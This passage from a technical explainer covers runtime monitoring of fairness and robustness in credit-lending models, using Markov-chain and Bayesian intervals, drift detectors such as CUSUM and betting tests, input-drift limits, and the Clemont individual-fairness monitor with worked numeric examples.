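The bounds so far treat decisions as independent, but a lender with a monthly budget might become stricter after a run of approvals. Henzinger and colleagues allow for some dependence by modelling the lender and its applicants as a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. In their simplest lending chain, an applicant from A or B arrives, the lender approves or refuses, and an approved borrower repays or defaults. The monitor observes each state but is not given the probabilities.

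The user writes the score as an arithmetic expression over those probabilities, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Demographic parity needs only one subtraction, but equal opportunity also depends on the missing outcomes of refused applicants. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, write each group's term as

P(repaid | approved, group) × P(approved | group) / *c*,

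where *c* is the share of creditworthy people in the group. They assume that *c* is known, which for most lenders it isn't.

Each time the system visits a state, the next state is drawn independently from the same distribution. The monitor pairs the first applicant from A with the first from B, the second with the second, and so on, and records the difference between their decisions as 1, 0 or −1. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average. To estimate a product of two probabilities from the same state, it uses separate visits for the two factors, because one visit can't lead to two different next states.

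Treating the expression as a whole avoids splitting the error probability among its parts, which helps most when the expression is long. Unequal group sizes reduce this gain. The lender's trace has only 200 pairs, so 600 records from A go unused and the half-width is 19.2 points, compared with 15.7 for separate intervals. With 500 applicants in each group, pairing would be slightly better, with a half-width of 12.1 points compared with 13.2.

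The method assumes that the probabilities never change, which rules out retraining, and that the chain keeps returning to every state. On a 2017 laptop, each update took an average of 13 microseconds for demographic parity and 22 for equal opportunity. The longest expression, which measured how much qualified students spend on meeting a college's entry standard, took 54 microseconds.

Often the monitor can't see the whole state. It might see the group and the decision but not the remaining budget, and then the next decision can depend on things missing from the trace. To get an interval anyway, Henzinger and colleagues add three assumptions:

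- The system has been running long enough to settle into a steady pattern.
- It doesn't move in a fixed cycle.
- The user knows an upper limit on its *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps it needs to forget where it started.

The third assumption makes the interval much wider. For a pattern of two observations, such as "B, approved", the half-width is about 6√τ times Hoeffding's, where τ is the limit on the mixing time. In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, the best available limit was about 170,590 steps, which makes the interval roughly 2,500 times as wide. After 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible value. Reducing the error on demographic parity to 10 points would take about 10¹² observations, or millions of years at a few hundred decisions a day.

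In a small artificial example, replacing a limit of 205 steps with a better one of 7.45 made the intervals about five times narrower. Updates took an average of 47 microseconds for demographic parity and 18 for a simpler score, and the slowest took 3.2 seconds.

The monitor for partly observed systems is meant for cases where something hidden carries over from one decision to the next, and it is useful only with a good upper bound on the mixing time. A hidden credit score alone doesn't require it. If applicants arrive independently and the model decides each case separately, the approvals in each group behave like independent tosses of the same coin, and the ordinary bounds apply.

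Both kinds of monitor date from 2023. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* covered fully observed chains, and *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extended the approach to hidden states. The 2025 paper combined them and added time-uniform bounds. Its lending and college experiments still used pointwise bounds, and it compared the time-uniform bounds only on a simulated coin.

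### Frequentist and Bayesian verdicts

All the intervals so far are *frequentist*. The underlying gap is a fixed number, and the 95% describes how often the method would be right over many possible traces. A *Bayesian* monitor starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution expressing the lender's initial beliefs about the approval rates, and updates it with each record. Its 95% is a degree of belief that the gap lies in the interval, given the one observed trace.

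If the lender starts with every approval rate equally likely, its 1,000 decisions give a probability of about 98% that the model favours A. This probability is easier to explain to a manager than a confidence interval, but it depends on the prior. If the lender instead starts with a prior equivalent to 200 imaginary applicants in each group, 56% of them approved, the estimated gap falls from 8 points to 5.2, because the imaginary applicants make up half of B's total but only a fifth of A's.

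*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* tested frequentist and Bayesian intervals on the lending and college examples. The frequentist intervals were centred on the true values. The Bayesian intervals varied greatly with the prior and often missed the true value, although they settled faster when the prior was close to the truth. The Bayesian updates were slower, at 29 to 185 microseconds, but still fast enough for lending.

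A Bayesian probability depends only on the trace and the prior, so its meaning doesn't change with the number of readings, but it doesn't limit false alarms. If the lender treated all rates as equally likely at the start and raised an alarm whenever the probability of bias against B passed 95%, a perfectly fair model would eventually set it off. A time-uniform bound or a betting test is therefore better for alarms that lead to an investigation or a suspended model. Both also require choices in advance, such as the constant *k* or the rule for setting stakes. A poor choice widens the interval or delays the alarm, whereas a poor prior can make a Bayesian interval wrong.

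## Detecting that a score has changed

An interval that assumes a constant rate can be badly wrong once the model changes. Suppose the lender's model approves 58% of each group over its first 10,000 decisions. A new version then approves 62% of applicants from A and 42% from B, a gap of 20 points. After the new version has made *m* decisions, the average gap over the whole history is 20*m* / (10,000 + *m*) points. This average reaches 5 points after about 3,300 decisions by the new version, which by then has refused about 107 more applicants from B than the old one would have.

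Cano and colleagues distinguish the average of a score over a history from its current value. Here the average is 5 points and the current value is 20, and both are correct. An annual report might use the average, but an alarm should use the current value. They also show that a monitor that assumes a constant rate can give a wrong result with high confidence. In their example, a process rarely switches between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. After a long stretch with the first coin, the monitor reports a strong bias towards heads, although heads and tails are equally common in the long run.

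### How much of the past to keep

A monitor can track the current value by forgetting old records, but a score based on fewer records is noisier. The table shows this trade-off for the 20-point change. The noise is the standard error of the gap before the change, and the delays are for the expected score.

| Memory | Noise | Decisions until the score reaches 5 points | Until it reaches 10 points |
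|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1.2 points | 3,333 | 10,000 |
| Last 1,000 decisions | 3.9 points | 250 | 500 |
| Last 250 decisions | 7.8 points | 63 | 125 |
| Fading memory, 0.2% per decision | 3.9 points | 144 | 346 |

With *fading memory*, the monitor multiplies its counts of applicants and approvals by 0.998 before adding each new decision. A decision made 1,000 decisions ago then counts about 14% as much as a new one. The resulting estimate is as noisy as one from a window of 1,000 decisions. It reacts faster at first because the newest decisions count most, but it takes about 1,500 decisions to register 95% of a change, compared with 950 for the window.

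Reacting quickly is of little use if random variation alone often pushes the score past the limit. With a window of 1,000 and a limit of 5 points in either direction, a perfectly fair model's score would exceed the limit in about one in five non-overlapping windows.

Some algorithms adjust the size of the window automatically. ADWIN, which is widely used, lets the window grow while its older and newer parts agree. It tries many places to split the window, and if the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. If the monitor requires a difference of four standard errors, it needs about 650 decisions to detect the 20-point gap and about 3,200 to detect a gap of 10. With the same margin, a fixed window of 1,000 decisions would need a limit of 15.6 points, so it would take 780 decisions to detect the larger gap and would usually miss the smaller one.

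A shorter memory does not always help. In *Towards Fair ML*, Kruyt (2023) simulated a fraud model that became biased against one age group at some point in 10,000 records. One method compared each reading with fixed limits, using either all the records so far or only the last 1,000. When a medium-sized bias began abruptly at record 500, the shorter memory detected it sooner. When the same bias began at record 8,500, the method detected it in 52% of runs with all the records but in only 25% with the last 1,000. The shorter memory also raised false alarms before the bias began in more of the runs (56% compared with 45%).

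Using a rolling window doesn't prevent the false alarms that come from repeated testing. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined what it calls the industry standard, a rolling-window test at the 5% level repeated after every observation. On two datasets, the test raised false alarms in 67% and 75% of the streams that had not changed.

### Control charts

A *control chart* is a method from factory quality control for deciding when a series of measurements has left its normal range. The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would not be alarming individually. If *g* is this week's gap and *k* is an allowance for gaps the lender tolerates, the chart updates its sum *S* by

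*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Suppose the weekly gap is 8 points, the allowance is 6 and the threshold is 9. The sum grows by 2 points a week, through 2, 4, 6 and 8, and reaches 10 in week five, when the alarm goes off. A rule that checks each week against a limit of 10 points never fires. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long run of good weeks from delaying a later alarm.

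With 1,000 decisions a week, the measured gap varies from week to week with a standard error of 3.9 points, so the single-week rule would sometimes fire by chance. The chart still takes about five weeks on average to detect a true gap of 8 points. If the true gap is a tolerable 4 points, the chart raises a false alarm roughly once every 60 weeks. To raise as few false alarms, the single-week rule would need a limit of just over 12 points, and it would then take about seven weeks to detect the 8-point gap.

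In September 2026, Narla applied such a chart to demographic parity in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. Narla adjusted the decision thresholds of 21 models to make them fairer, then simulated a shift that undid 60% of the adjustment's effect step by step. The chart added up the amount by which the gap exceeded 11 points (a limit of 10 plus a slack of 1) and raised an alarm when the sum passed 10.

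It flagged nine models within two steps, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five more seven to eight steps into the shift, all trained on the same law-school data. It never flagged the other seven. The gap for one of those peaked near 13 points, but too briefly for the sum to reach the threshold.

The test used a smooth, artificial change, so it does not show how well the chart works on noisy records. Some of the early alarms also depend on tiny groups, because the score compares the best- and worst-treated groups regardless of their size. For one of the nine models, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records reduces the gap from 37 points to 8.

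Commercial monitors usually judge each window separately. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* describes how SageMaker Clarify can compute the demographic parity difference every two days and compare it with an allowed range, such as −10 to 10 points. Clarify sends an alert only if the score's whole confidence interval is outside the range. This prevents many false alarms but makes the monitor less sensitive when a window contains few decisions. With 600 decisions in two days, a 95% interval is about ±10 points, so the measured gap must exceed 20 points to trigger an alert.

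If the true gap were 15 points, Clarify would send an alert in about one window in six, while a chart with Narla's settings would raise an alarm after about three windows on average. Those settings are also less strict, since at a true gap of exactly 10 points the chart would raise an alarm after about 16 windows on average, compared with 40 for Clarify. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*, Model Monitor, the service that runs Clarify's checks, closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 and will get no new features.

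The threshold *h* is hard to set in advance. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) ran a cumulative-sum chart on the equalized-odds gap of simulated medical models, with 1,200 patients per window, and set the threshold at a multiple of the gap's pre-shift standard deviation.

| Threshold | Shifts detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
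| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

Results differed widely between the three simulated populations, which the averages don't show. With the threshold at six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from one population and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The population with the seven missed shifts had the noisiest gap before the shift, so the rule gave it the highest threshold even though its shift was the hardest to see. A lender should therefore set *h* from its own records and check it again when its applicants change.

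When Kruyt used error rates as the score, the cumulative-sum chart raised false alarms in 44% of the runs that contained no bias. Waiting for the 14th alert removed almost 80% of false alarms and only 6% of true ones, but Kruyt chose 14 after seeing the results.

### Betting tests that restart

A betting test with one starting point is slow to detect a late change because the gambler may lose nearly all their wealth while the model is still fair. The lender's first 10,000 decisions include 2,000 applicants from B, enough for 2,000 rounds. With a fixed stake of 0.16, the gambler typically has about three millionths of the starting wealth left after those rounds. Once the 20-point gap appears, the wealth grows by about 2.6% a round, so it takes roughly 610 rounds, or 3,060 decisions, to reach the threshold of 20.

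The solution is to start a new game in every round, each with a wealth of 1, so that one of them always starts near the change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, explain two ways to combine the games. The monitor can track the largest wealth, as a cumulative-sum chart does, or the total. The total *M* needs only one stored number:

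*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜ*r*ₜ)

As before, λ is the stake. The return *r* is the lender's *D*_A − *D*_B.

If the model is fair, no game is expected to gain, so the expected total when the monitor stops is at most the expected number of rounds. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 rounds, or 5,000 decisions. The game that starts when the 20-point gap appears typically reaches 1,000 by itself in about 270 rounds, or 1,350 decisions. The total reaches 1,000 sooner because neighbouring games add to it.

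As with Xu's registered monitor, this guarantee is weaker than the one for a single start. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the single-start guarantee for models of an agent's surroundings. Even with an average wait of 1,000 rounds, some false alarms can come much earlier, and keeping the old threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 rounds, or 100 decisions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only the first false alarm, not the number of alarms after the monitor restarts.

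The lender's return averages zero when the approval rates are equal. To detect a change from an existing gap of 8 points, the monitor must estimate that gap from earlier records and subtract it from each return. Zhou and colleagues prove that using such a calibration set preserves the guarantee as the set grows. In their experiments, sets of 30 records were enough. Their monitors can also change what they bet on as they learn. On three real streams of text or images, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate.

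Xu uses another form of restart that shows the direction of a change. The monitor starts a new confidence sequence every month and raises an alarm when the sequences no longer share a value. For the lender, a sequence started in January might put the gap between 0 and 6 points and one started in August between 8 and 15, so no constant gap could fit both.

Xu's rule guarantees an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. On the mortgage data, it detected a fall in the frozen model's calibration slope in April 2018, although the slope was still above the lowest acceptable value. A lender needs separate monitors to tell whether the score has changed and whether it is acceptable.

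### When decisions change the population

Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so a lender's decisions today affect the scores of the applicants it will see later. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, monitor the difference between two groups' average credit scores as those scores change.

Their method assumes that the effect of each decision on the average is known. In a group of *N* people, a repaid loan raises one person's score by 1 and the average by 1/*N*, a default lowers both by the same amounts, and a refusal leaves them unchanged, except that scores cannot go above the maximum or below zero. The method doesn't require knowing the lender's policy or who is likely to repay.

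To estimate the current average, the monitor subtracts the known changes so far from each observed score, averages the results to estimate the starting value, and adds the changes back:

estimate = (1/*t*) Σₛ (*x*ₛ − changes before *s*) + changes before *t*

Suppose the first three applicants from a group of 10 people have scores of 6, 4 and 5. The first two repay, and each repayment raises the group's average score by 0.1. Subtracting the increases that came before each score gives 6, 3.9 and 4.8, which average 4.9. Adding back the total increase of 0.2 gives a current average of 5.1. This estimate uses every old record, whereas a window would have to discard some.

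The error bound is pointwise. If scores ranged from 0 to 10, the paper's formula would give a margin of error of ±3.1 points for the difference between groups after 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. A tighter standard constant would halve this margin.

In the first of two simulated experiments, a bank either maximised profit alone or did so while equalising opportunity between the groups. The monitor tracked the true difference correctly in both cases, taking about 3 microseconds per update. In the long run, the bank that only maximised profit produced the fairer distribution of credit scores, as earlier research had also found. In the second experiment, an agency divided its inspectors between locations, and incidents became rarer where it sent more inspectors. The monitor compared the chances of discovering an incident at two locations, taking 28 microseconds per update.

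The simulated populations followed exactly the rules the researchers gave the monitor, so the experiments don't show what happens when those rules are wrong. If a default actually lowers a borrower's score by 2 points, the monitor accounts for only half of the fall. Some of the rest shows up in later applicants' scores, but if defaults are spread evenly over time, the estimate still misses half of what the rule left out. The lending model also assumes that applicants are a random sample of their group and that the bank learns at once whether they repay, though neither is true of most lenders.

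### What kind of change it was

An alarm shows that a score moved, but the right response depends on the cause.

| What changed | Example | What the trace shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A credit bureau starts leaving a field blank | Different feature values | Follow the field back to its source |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | A large employer is about to close | Nothing until outcomes arrive | Compare repayment rates at the same score |
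| The mix of groups | More of B's applicants are new customers | Different shares, but the same approval rate for each kind of applicant | Recompute the score with the old mix |
| The model version | A vendor replaces its model | Different decisions on the same inputs | Use the version field, replay or fixed probes |

A change in who applies is easily mistaken for a change in how the model treats applicants. In the next table, the model approves 70% of returning customers and 40% of new ones in both groups and both months. The only change is that more of group B's applicants are new customers in June.

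| | Approved | A, January | A, June | B, January | B, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning customers | 70% | 480 | 480 | 120 | 60 |
| New customers | 40% | 320 | 320 | 80 | 140 |
| Group's approval rate | | 58% | 58% | 58% | 49% |

The demographic parity difference rises from 0 to 9 points, and any of the monitors above could raise an alarm. To check whether the change in mix caused this, the lender can apply January's mix to June's approval rates. For B, this gives 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, so the change in mix accounts for the entire gap. If the model had become stricter with B, some of the gap would remain. This calculation can only adjust for factors the lender recorded and doesn't explain why the mix changed.

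Inputs can also change because the population has changed or because the software that prepares the data has a fault, and these causes need different responses. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce both on older records with known outcomes to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. On real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally made both estimates more accurate.

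### Why input drift is weak evidence of harm

Many monitors raise an alarm when the inputs no longer look like the training data, because this check doesn't require waiting for outcomes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows that such an alarm may not indicate a harmful loss of accuracy. On four datasets, including one on credit default, it tested five detectors that look for any shift, harmful or not. All five separated the new data from the old with a score of at least 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the model's accuracy had fallen by less than 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for a harmful shift.

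Accuracy depends on how often inputs fall where the model makes mistakes. If the lender suddenly receives many applications from high earners whose outcomes the model predicts accurately, the inputs change greatly but accuracy may even improve.

A shift that counts as harmless by this standard can still be unfair. Group B makes up a fifth of the lender's applicants, so if accuracy for B fell by 20 points and stayed the same for A, overall accuracy would fall by only 4 points. Input monitors can also miss harm, as Solozobov's experiment showed by relabelling fraud without changing the inputs.

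Newer methods therefore try to detect harm directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) bases its method on disagreement between models and proves that the method detects deterioration under certain assumptions about how the data change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two other methods. Amoukou and co-workers train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Prinster and co-workers use a test that adapts to mild input shifts and raises an alarm for harmful ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's average error has risen too far above its normal level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm.

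To monitor fairness, the lender would have to run such a test separately for each group, with equally good error estimates for both. Until outcomes arrive, input drift is a good reason to examine the affected records or collect their outcomes sooner, but it does not show that the model has become less accurate or less fair.

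## Checking robustness and individual fairness on similar inputs

To check whether a model treats two similar applicants alike, a monitor has to compare individual decisions. Group scores can't show this because they are computed by counting decisions.

### One condition, several distances

Let D(*x*) be the model's output for the input *x*. Input-output robustness for two inputs *x* and *x*′ requires that

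if d_X(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε, then d_Z(D(*x*), D(*x*′)) ≤ δ.

Here d_X is the distance between inputs and d_Z is the distance between outputs. The radius ε sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar, and δ is the largest difference in output that the user tolerates. For yes-or-no decisions, the output distance is 0 if the decisions match and 1 if they differ, so any δ below 1 requires identical decisions.

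Gupta and colleagues derive three familiar properties from this condition by changing the input distance.

| Property | When two inputs count as close | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Their raw values differ very little | A photo, and a copy with noise too faint to see |
| Semantic robustness | A second model gives them similar *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning | A street in clear weather and in light fog |
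| Individual fairness | Two people's features differ little | Two applicants with nearly the same finances |

An older form of individual fairness, which *FairExpand* (2025) credits to Dwork and co-workers, requires d_Z ≤ *L* × d_X for every pair of people, where *L* is a constant. The allowed difference in outputs therefore shrinks as two people become more alike, and identical people must receive identical outputs. The version with a radius applies the same limit to all pairs within the radius and no limit to pairs outside it.

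The condition also has local, global and runtime versions, which differ in the pairs they cover. The *local* version fixes one input and pairs it with every input within the radius. Verification tools usually try to prove this version, as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes for image classifiers. The *global* version covers every possible pair, while the *runtime* version covers only the pairs in the execution trace.

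Few yes-or-no models can meet the global version. If a lender refuses applicants with low incomes and approves those with high incomes, the decision must change at some income, and two possible applicants on either side of that point can be arbitrarily similar. The model violates the runtime version only if two such people apply.

Once a trace contains a violation, no later decision can remove it. A verdict on the whole trace is therefore of little use after the first alarm, so the lender should track the share of new decisions that conflict with an earlier one.

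### How Clemont finds a conflict

Clemont, the tool of Gupta and colleagues, stores every past decision. When a new one arrives, it

1. searches the store for earlier inputs within the radius,
2. reports those whose output differs by more than the tolerance, and
3. adds the new decision to the store.

Suppose three people apply to the lender in this order. The monitor scales each feature to run from 0 to 1. It divides income by 100,000, converts credit score to its relative position between 300 and 850, and divides years in the job by 40.

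| Applicant | Income | Credit score | Years | Scaled values | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 655 | 2 | 0.38, 0.645, 0.05 | Refuse |
| 2 | 60,000 | 700 | 6 | 0.60, 0.727, 0.15 | Approve |
| 3 | 41,000 | 660 | 3 | 0.41, 0.655, 0.075 | Approve |

The lender uses the L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any one feature, and a radius of 0.05. Applicant 2 is 0.22 away from applicant 1, with the largest difference in income, so the monitor reports nothing. Applicant 3 is 0.03 away from applicant 1 and received the opposite decision, so the monitor raises an alarm and identifies applicant 1 as the earlier case.

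A person then has to judge whether the conflict matters. Applicant 3 is slightly better on all three features, and any threshold will separate some similar applicants. If the model's scores were 0.57 and 0.61, with a threshold of 0.60, a monitor that compared scores with a tolerance of 0.05 would not have flagged the pair. Applicant 1 also left the income box blank, so the 38,000 is only a median and the two applicants may be less alike than they appear.

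### Searching a growing store

*Brute force* compares the new input with every stored one, so its running time grows with the number of records times the number of features. Faster methods use an *index*, which arranges the stored inputs so that a search can skip most of them. One such index, a *k-d tree*, repeatedly divides the space of inputs in two. When few inputs match, its worst-case search time grows with *d* × *n*^(1 − 1/*d*) for *n* records and *d* features. For a million records, *n*^(1 − 1/*d*) is 10,000 with three features but about 500,000 with 20, so with 20 features the tree saves little time over brute force.

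Most indexes don't allow cheap additions, and rebuilding one after every decision would take too long. Clemont therefore keeps the newest decisions in a short list. It searches the index for older cases and the list by brute force, and after τ new decisions it moves the list into the index and rebuilds it. If a rebuild takes *F* seconds and brute force takes *c* seconds per listed record, the average cost per decision, apart from the index search, is about

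*F*/τ + *c*τ/2,

which is lowest at τ = √(2*F*/*c*). With a rebuild of 2 seconds and 1 microsecond per record, the lender should rebuild every 2,000 decisions, at a cost of 2 milliseconds per decision.

Gupta and colleagues also designed an index that can grow with the trace. It divides the input space into cells by splitting each feature into intervals as wide as the radius. Any earlier input within the radius of a new one must lie in the same cell or a neighbouring cell. Applicants 1 and 3 are in neighbouring cells, while applicant 2's income is four intervals away from applicant 3's, so the monitor can rule out that pair without computing a distance. Earlier records in the new input's own cell are all within the radius. If a neighbouring cell has records, the monitor checks exact distances, because two inputs in neighbouring cells can be almost twice the radius apart.

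The number of cells to check, including the input's own, grows from 27 with three features to about 3.5 billion with 20, too many to check one at a time. Clemont therefore stores the occupied cells in a *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph taken from hardware verification, which lets it check all the neighbours together.

The parallel version relies on the fact that two inputs are close in L∞ distance only if they are close in every feature. One worker can list past applicants with a similar income while another lists those with a similar credit score and time in the job. The applicants on both lists are the matches. Adding workers helps until the overhead of coordinating them outweighs the gain.

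To compare speeds on a long trace, the researchers ran the monitors over 10.5 million records from HIGGS, a physics data set, with 12 or 24 features and invented outputs. Decision diagrams were fastest with few features and a wide radius, where they beat k-d trees using the same distance. A wider radius means fewer cells and a smaller diagram, but it also sends more records to the exact check, so the diagrams did not get steadily faster as the radius grew. The k-d trees performed very well with straight-line (L2) distance. In a separate test on image data, decision diagrams became the slowest method as features were added, and parallel processing helped greatly.

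| Method | Where it does best |
|---|---|
| Brute force | Up to tens of thousands of records, even with many features |
| Periodically rebuilt k-d tree | Long traces with few features, especially with L2 distance |
| Decision diagram | Long traces with few features, a wide radius and L∞ distance |
| Parallel version | Many features and L∞ distance |

A lender that makes 300 decisions a day collects about 110,000 a year and can wait a second for each check, so brute force is enough. It is also the easiest method to implement correctly.

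### Violation rates in the experiments

For adversarial robustness, Gupta and colleagues ran the best and worst models from a public ranking on streams of images, some of which they had altered to fool the model. For individual fairness, they used ordinary and fairness-trained models from two earlier projects on three standard data sets about people. The table gives both projects' results for each data set.

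| Data | Decisions | Features | Violations, weaker or ordinary model | Violations, robust or fair model | Brute-force time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 20,000 | 3,100 | 94.8% | 19.6% | 3.7 ms |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 20,000 | 3,100 | 34.4% | 31.6% | 5.5 ms |
| ImageNet (images) | 10,000 | 150,500 | 76.7% | 18.6% | 260 ms |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 31 | 0.0% and 2.9% | 0.0% and 0.0% | 0.31 ms |
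| Adult (census) | 48,800 | 15 | 0.1% and 23.2% | 0.0% and 2.5% | 0.69 ms |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,200 | 18 | 1.8% and 55.4% | 0.2% and 40.6% | 0.31 ms |

The image results in the published table appear as 0.948, 0.196 and so on, under a percent sign. They are almost certainly fractions, because an undefended image model rarely withstands this kind of attack. The table above gives them as percentages. The fairness results must already be percentages, since some are far above 1.

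The benefit of training for robustness or fairness varied widely. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was small, probably because the weaker model there comes from a paper on robust training and so already had some defence. On COMPAS, one fairness-trained model still gave about two in five defendants a result that conflicted with the result for a similar earlier case. The radius was 0.16 in every feature, which is wide enough for some of those pairs to differ in ways that matter.

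The researchers' figures include exceptions to their claim that brute force was fastest in every category. On CIFAR-10, for example, a k-d tree with 16 parallel threads took 1.9 milliseconds, half as long as brute force. On ImageNet, an ordinary k-d tree needed 7.7 seconds per image. Memory was a greater obstacle there, at 64 to 75 gigabytes for 10,000 images. The fairness monitors needed at most 360 megabytes and ran on a laptop.

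For semantic robustness, the team added effects such as fog and frost to images and measured distance between embeddings. The violation rate usually fell as the effects became more severe. The researchers suspect that heavily altered images fell outside the radius, so the monitor no longer compared them with the originals. A drop in the violation rate can therefore result from worse inputs.

### Why a trace may hold no similar pairs

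The image streams contained close pairs because the experimenters put altered images into them. Ordinary traffic may contain none. Suppose each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The chance that two records are within 0.05 of each other in one feature is 2 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0975, and in *d* features it is 0.0975^*d*. A trace of *n* records has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which gives these expected numbers of close pairs:

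| Features | 1,000 records | 1 million records |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 463 | 463 million |
| 5 | 4 | 4.4 million |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 39 |
| 20 | Effectively none | 0.000000003 |

With 20 features, the monitor could run for a million decisions without finding a single pair of applicants close enough to count as similar. To get 39 pairs, the lender would have to widen the radius to 0.17, which would treat applicants whose incomes differed by 17,000 as similar.

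Real records are less evenly spread. Incomes cluster, a good credit score tends to go with a steady job, and many people share the same values for features such as marital status. This produces more close pairs than the table suggests, but mostly among typical applicants. Someone with an unusual history may never have a neighbour in the trace. The monitor should therefore report how many new decisions had at least one earlier input within the radius, separately for each group if possible. If 70% of decisions in A had a neighbour but only 20% in B, a low violation rate would be weak evidence about B.

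### Altering a logged input and querying again

The monitor can create the missing neighbours by slightly changing a logged input. It sends the changed input to the model as a probe and compares the two outputs. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a film review, in which changing "good" to "excellent" should leave the predicted sentiment the same. The tester only needs to know how the two outputs should be related, not the correct output for either input.

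That relation can have a direction. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) gives the form

f(φ(*x*)) ≥ f(*x*) − ε,

where φ is a change such as adding ten years to a patient's age, f is the model's output and ε is now a tolerance chosen in advance. The lender could require that 5,000 of extra income never lowers a score by more than 0.01. This rule would catch a drop that leaves the decision unchanged. It would also raise no objection to approving applicant 3 and refusing applicant 1, since applicant 3 is better on every feature.

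Some methods estimate how often small changes to an input alter the output. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) uses random noise to estimate a likely upper limit on a network's error. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) uses a method called RoMA to estimate the share of altered inputs that keep their label. RoMA makes up to 1,000 altered copies of an input and fits a bell curve to the model's confidence in its second choice, transforming the data first if necessary. On small networks where an exact count was possible, RoMA's estimates were within about one percentage point of that count. RoMA took around eight minutes per network, while the exact method took between 4 and 62 minutes on the networks it finished and failed to finish within 24 hours on the larger ones.

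The team then tested two versions of a language model that classifies film reviews. The better version kept its label 97.2% of the time when they replaced words with ones that have similar embeddings, and 94.6% of the time when they introduced typing errors. Anyone reporting a robustness score therefore needs to state which changes the tester made. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings, so some of the changed labels in the first test may have been correct. One version was more robust on negative reviews and the other on positive ones.

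The time and money spent on queries grow quickly. The word test took up to 36 minutes for the 1,821 reviews, and the typing test took more than ten hours. A lender that makes 20 altered copies of each of 1,000 applications needs 20,000 extra calls, which cost $20 at a tenth of a cent each. With 1,000 copies of each application, it needs a million calls, which cost $1,000. The lender can avoid most of these calls by testing only applicants near the threshold, where a small change is most likely to flip the decision.

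Random changes are also a weak test of robustness to deliberate attack. If none of 1,000 random copies changes the decision, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such copies would, but an attacker needs to find only one that does.

*BiasGuard* (Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second query to change live decisions. It reverses the protected attribute, such as sex, and queries the model again. If the decision changes, it generates synthetic people from the other group who resemble the applicant, obtains their scores, and averages their mean score with the original score. Every decision requires one extra model call, and every decision that changes requires another call for each synthetic person. The researchers report a 31% improvement in fairness with a 0.09% loss of accuracy. The first step can't detect anything in the lender's model because that model doesn't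 receive the group attribute.

For such a model, the lender can alter the financial features and compare how often the decision changes in each group. Suppose a 5% change in income flips the decision for 40 of the 800 applicants in A (5%) and 24 of the 200 in B (12%). Small errors in recorded income then change the decision more than twice as often for applicants in B, even if the approval rates are equal.

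### Who decides what counts as similar

Whether a pair counts as a violation can depend on how distance is measured. If the lender added up the differences between applicants 1 and 3 instead of taking the largest, the distance would be 0.064 and there would be no alarm. Scaling matters as much, since dividing income by 50,000 would put the pair 0.06 apart.

Choosing which features to include in the distance is partly a moral decision, because including a feature allows the model to treat people differently on account of it. If postcode is included, two otherwise identical applicants from different districts no longer count as similar, and the monitor won't flag the model for approving only one. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes several competing definitions of similarity. One compares people with identical non-sensitive features, which is too permissive when postcodes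 reveal ethnicity. Another compares a person with a hypothetical version of themselves whose protected attribute is different, which requires knowing what else would have changed.

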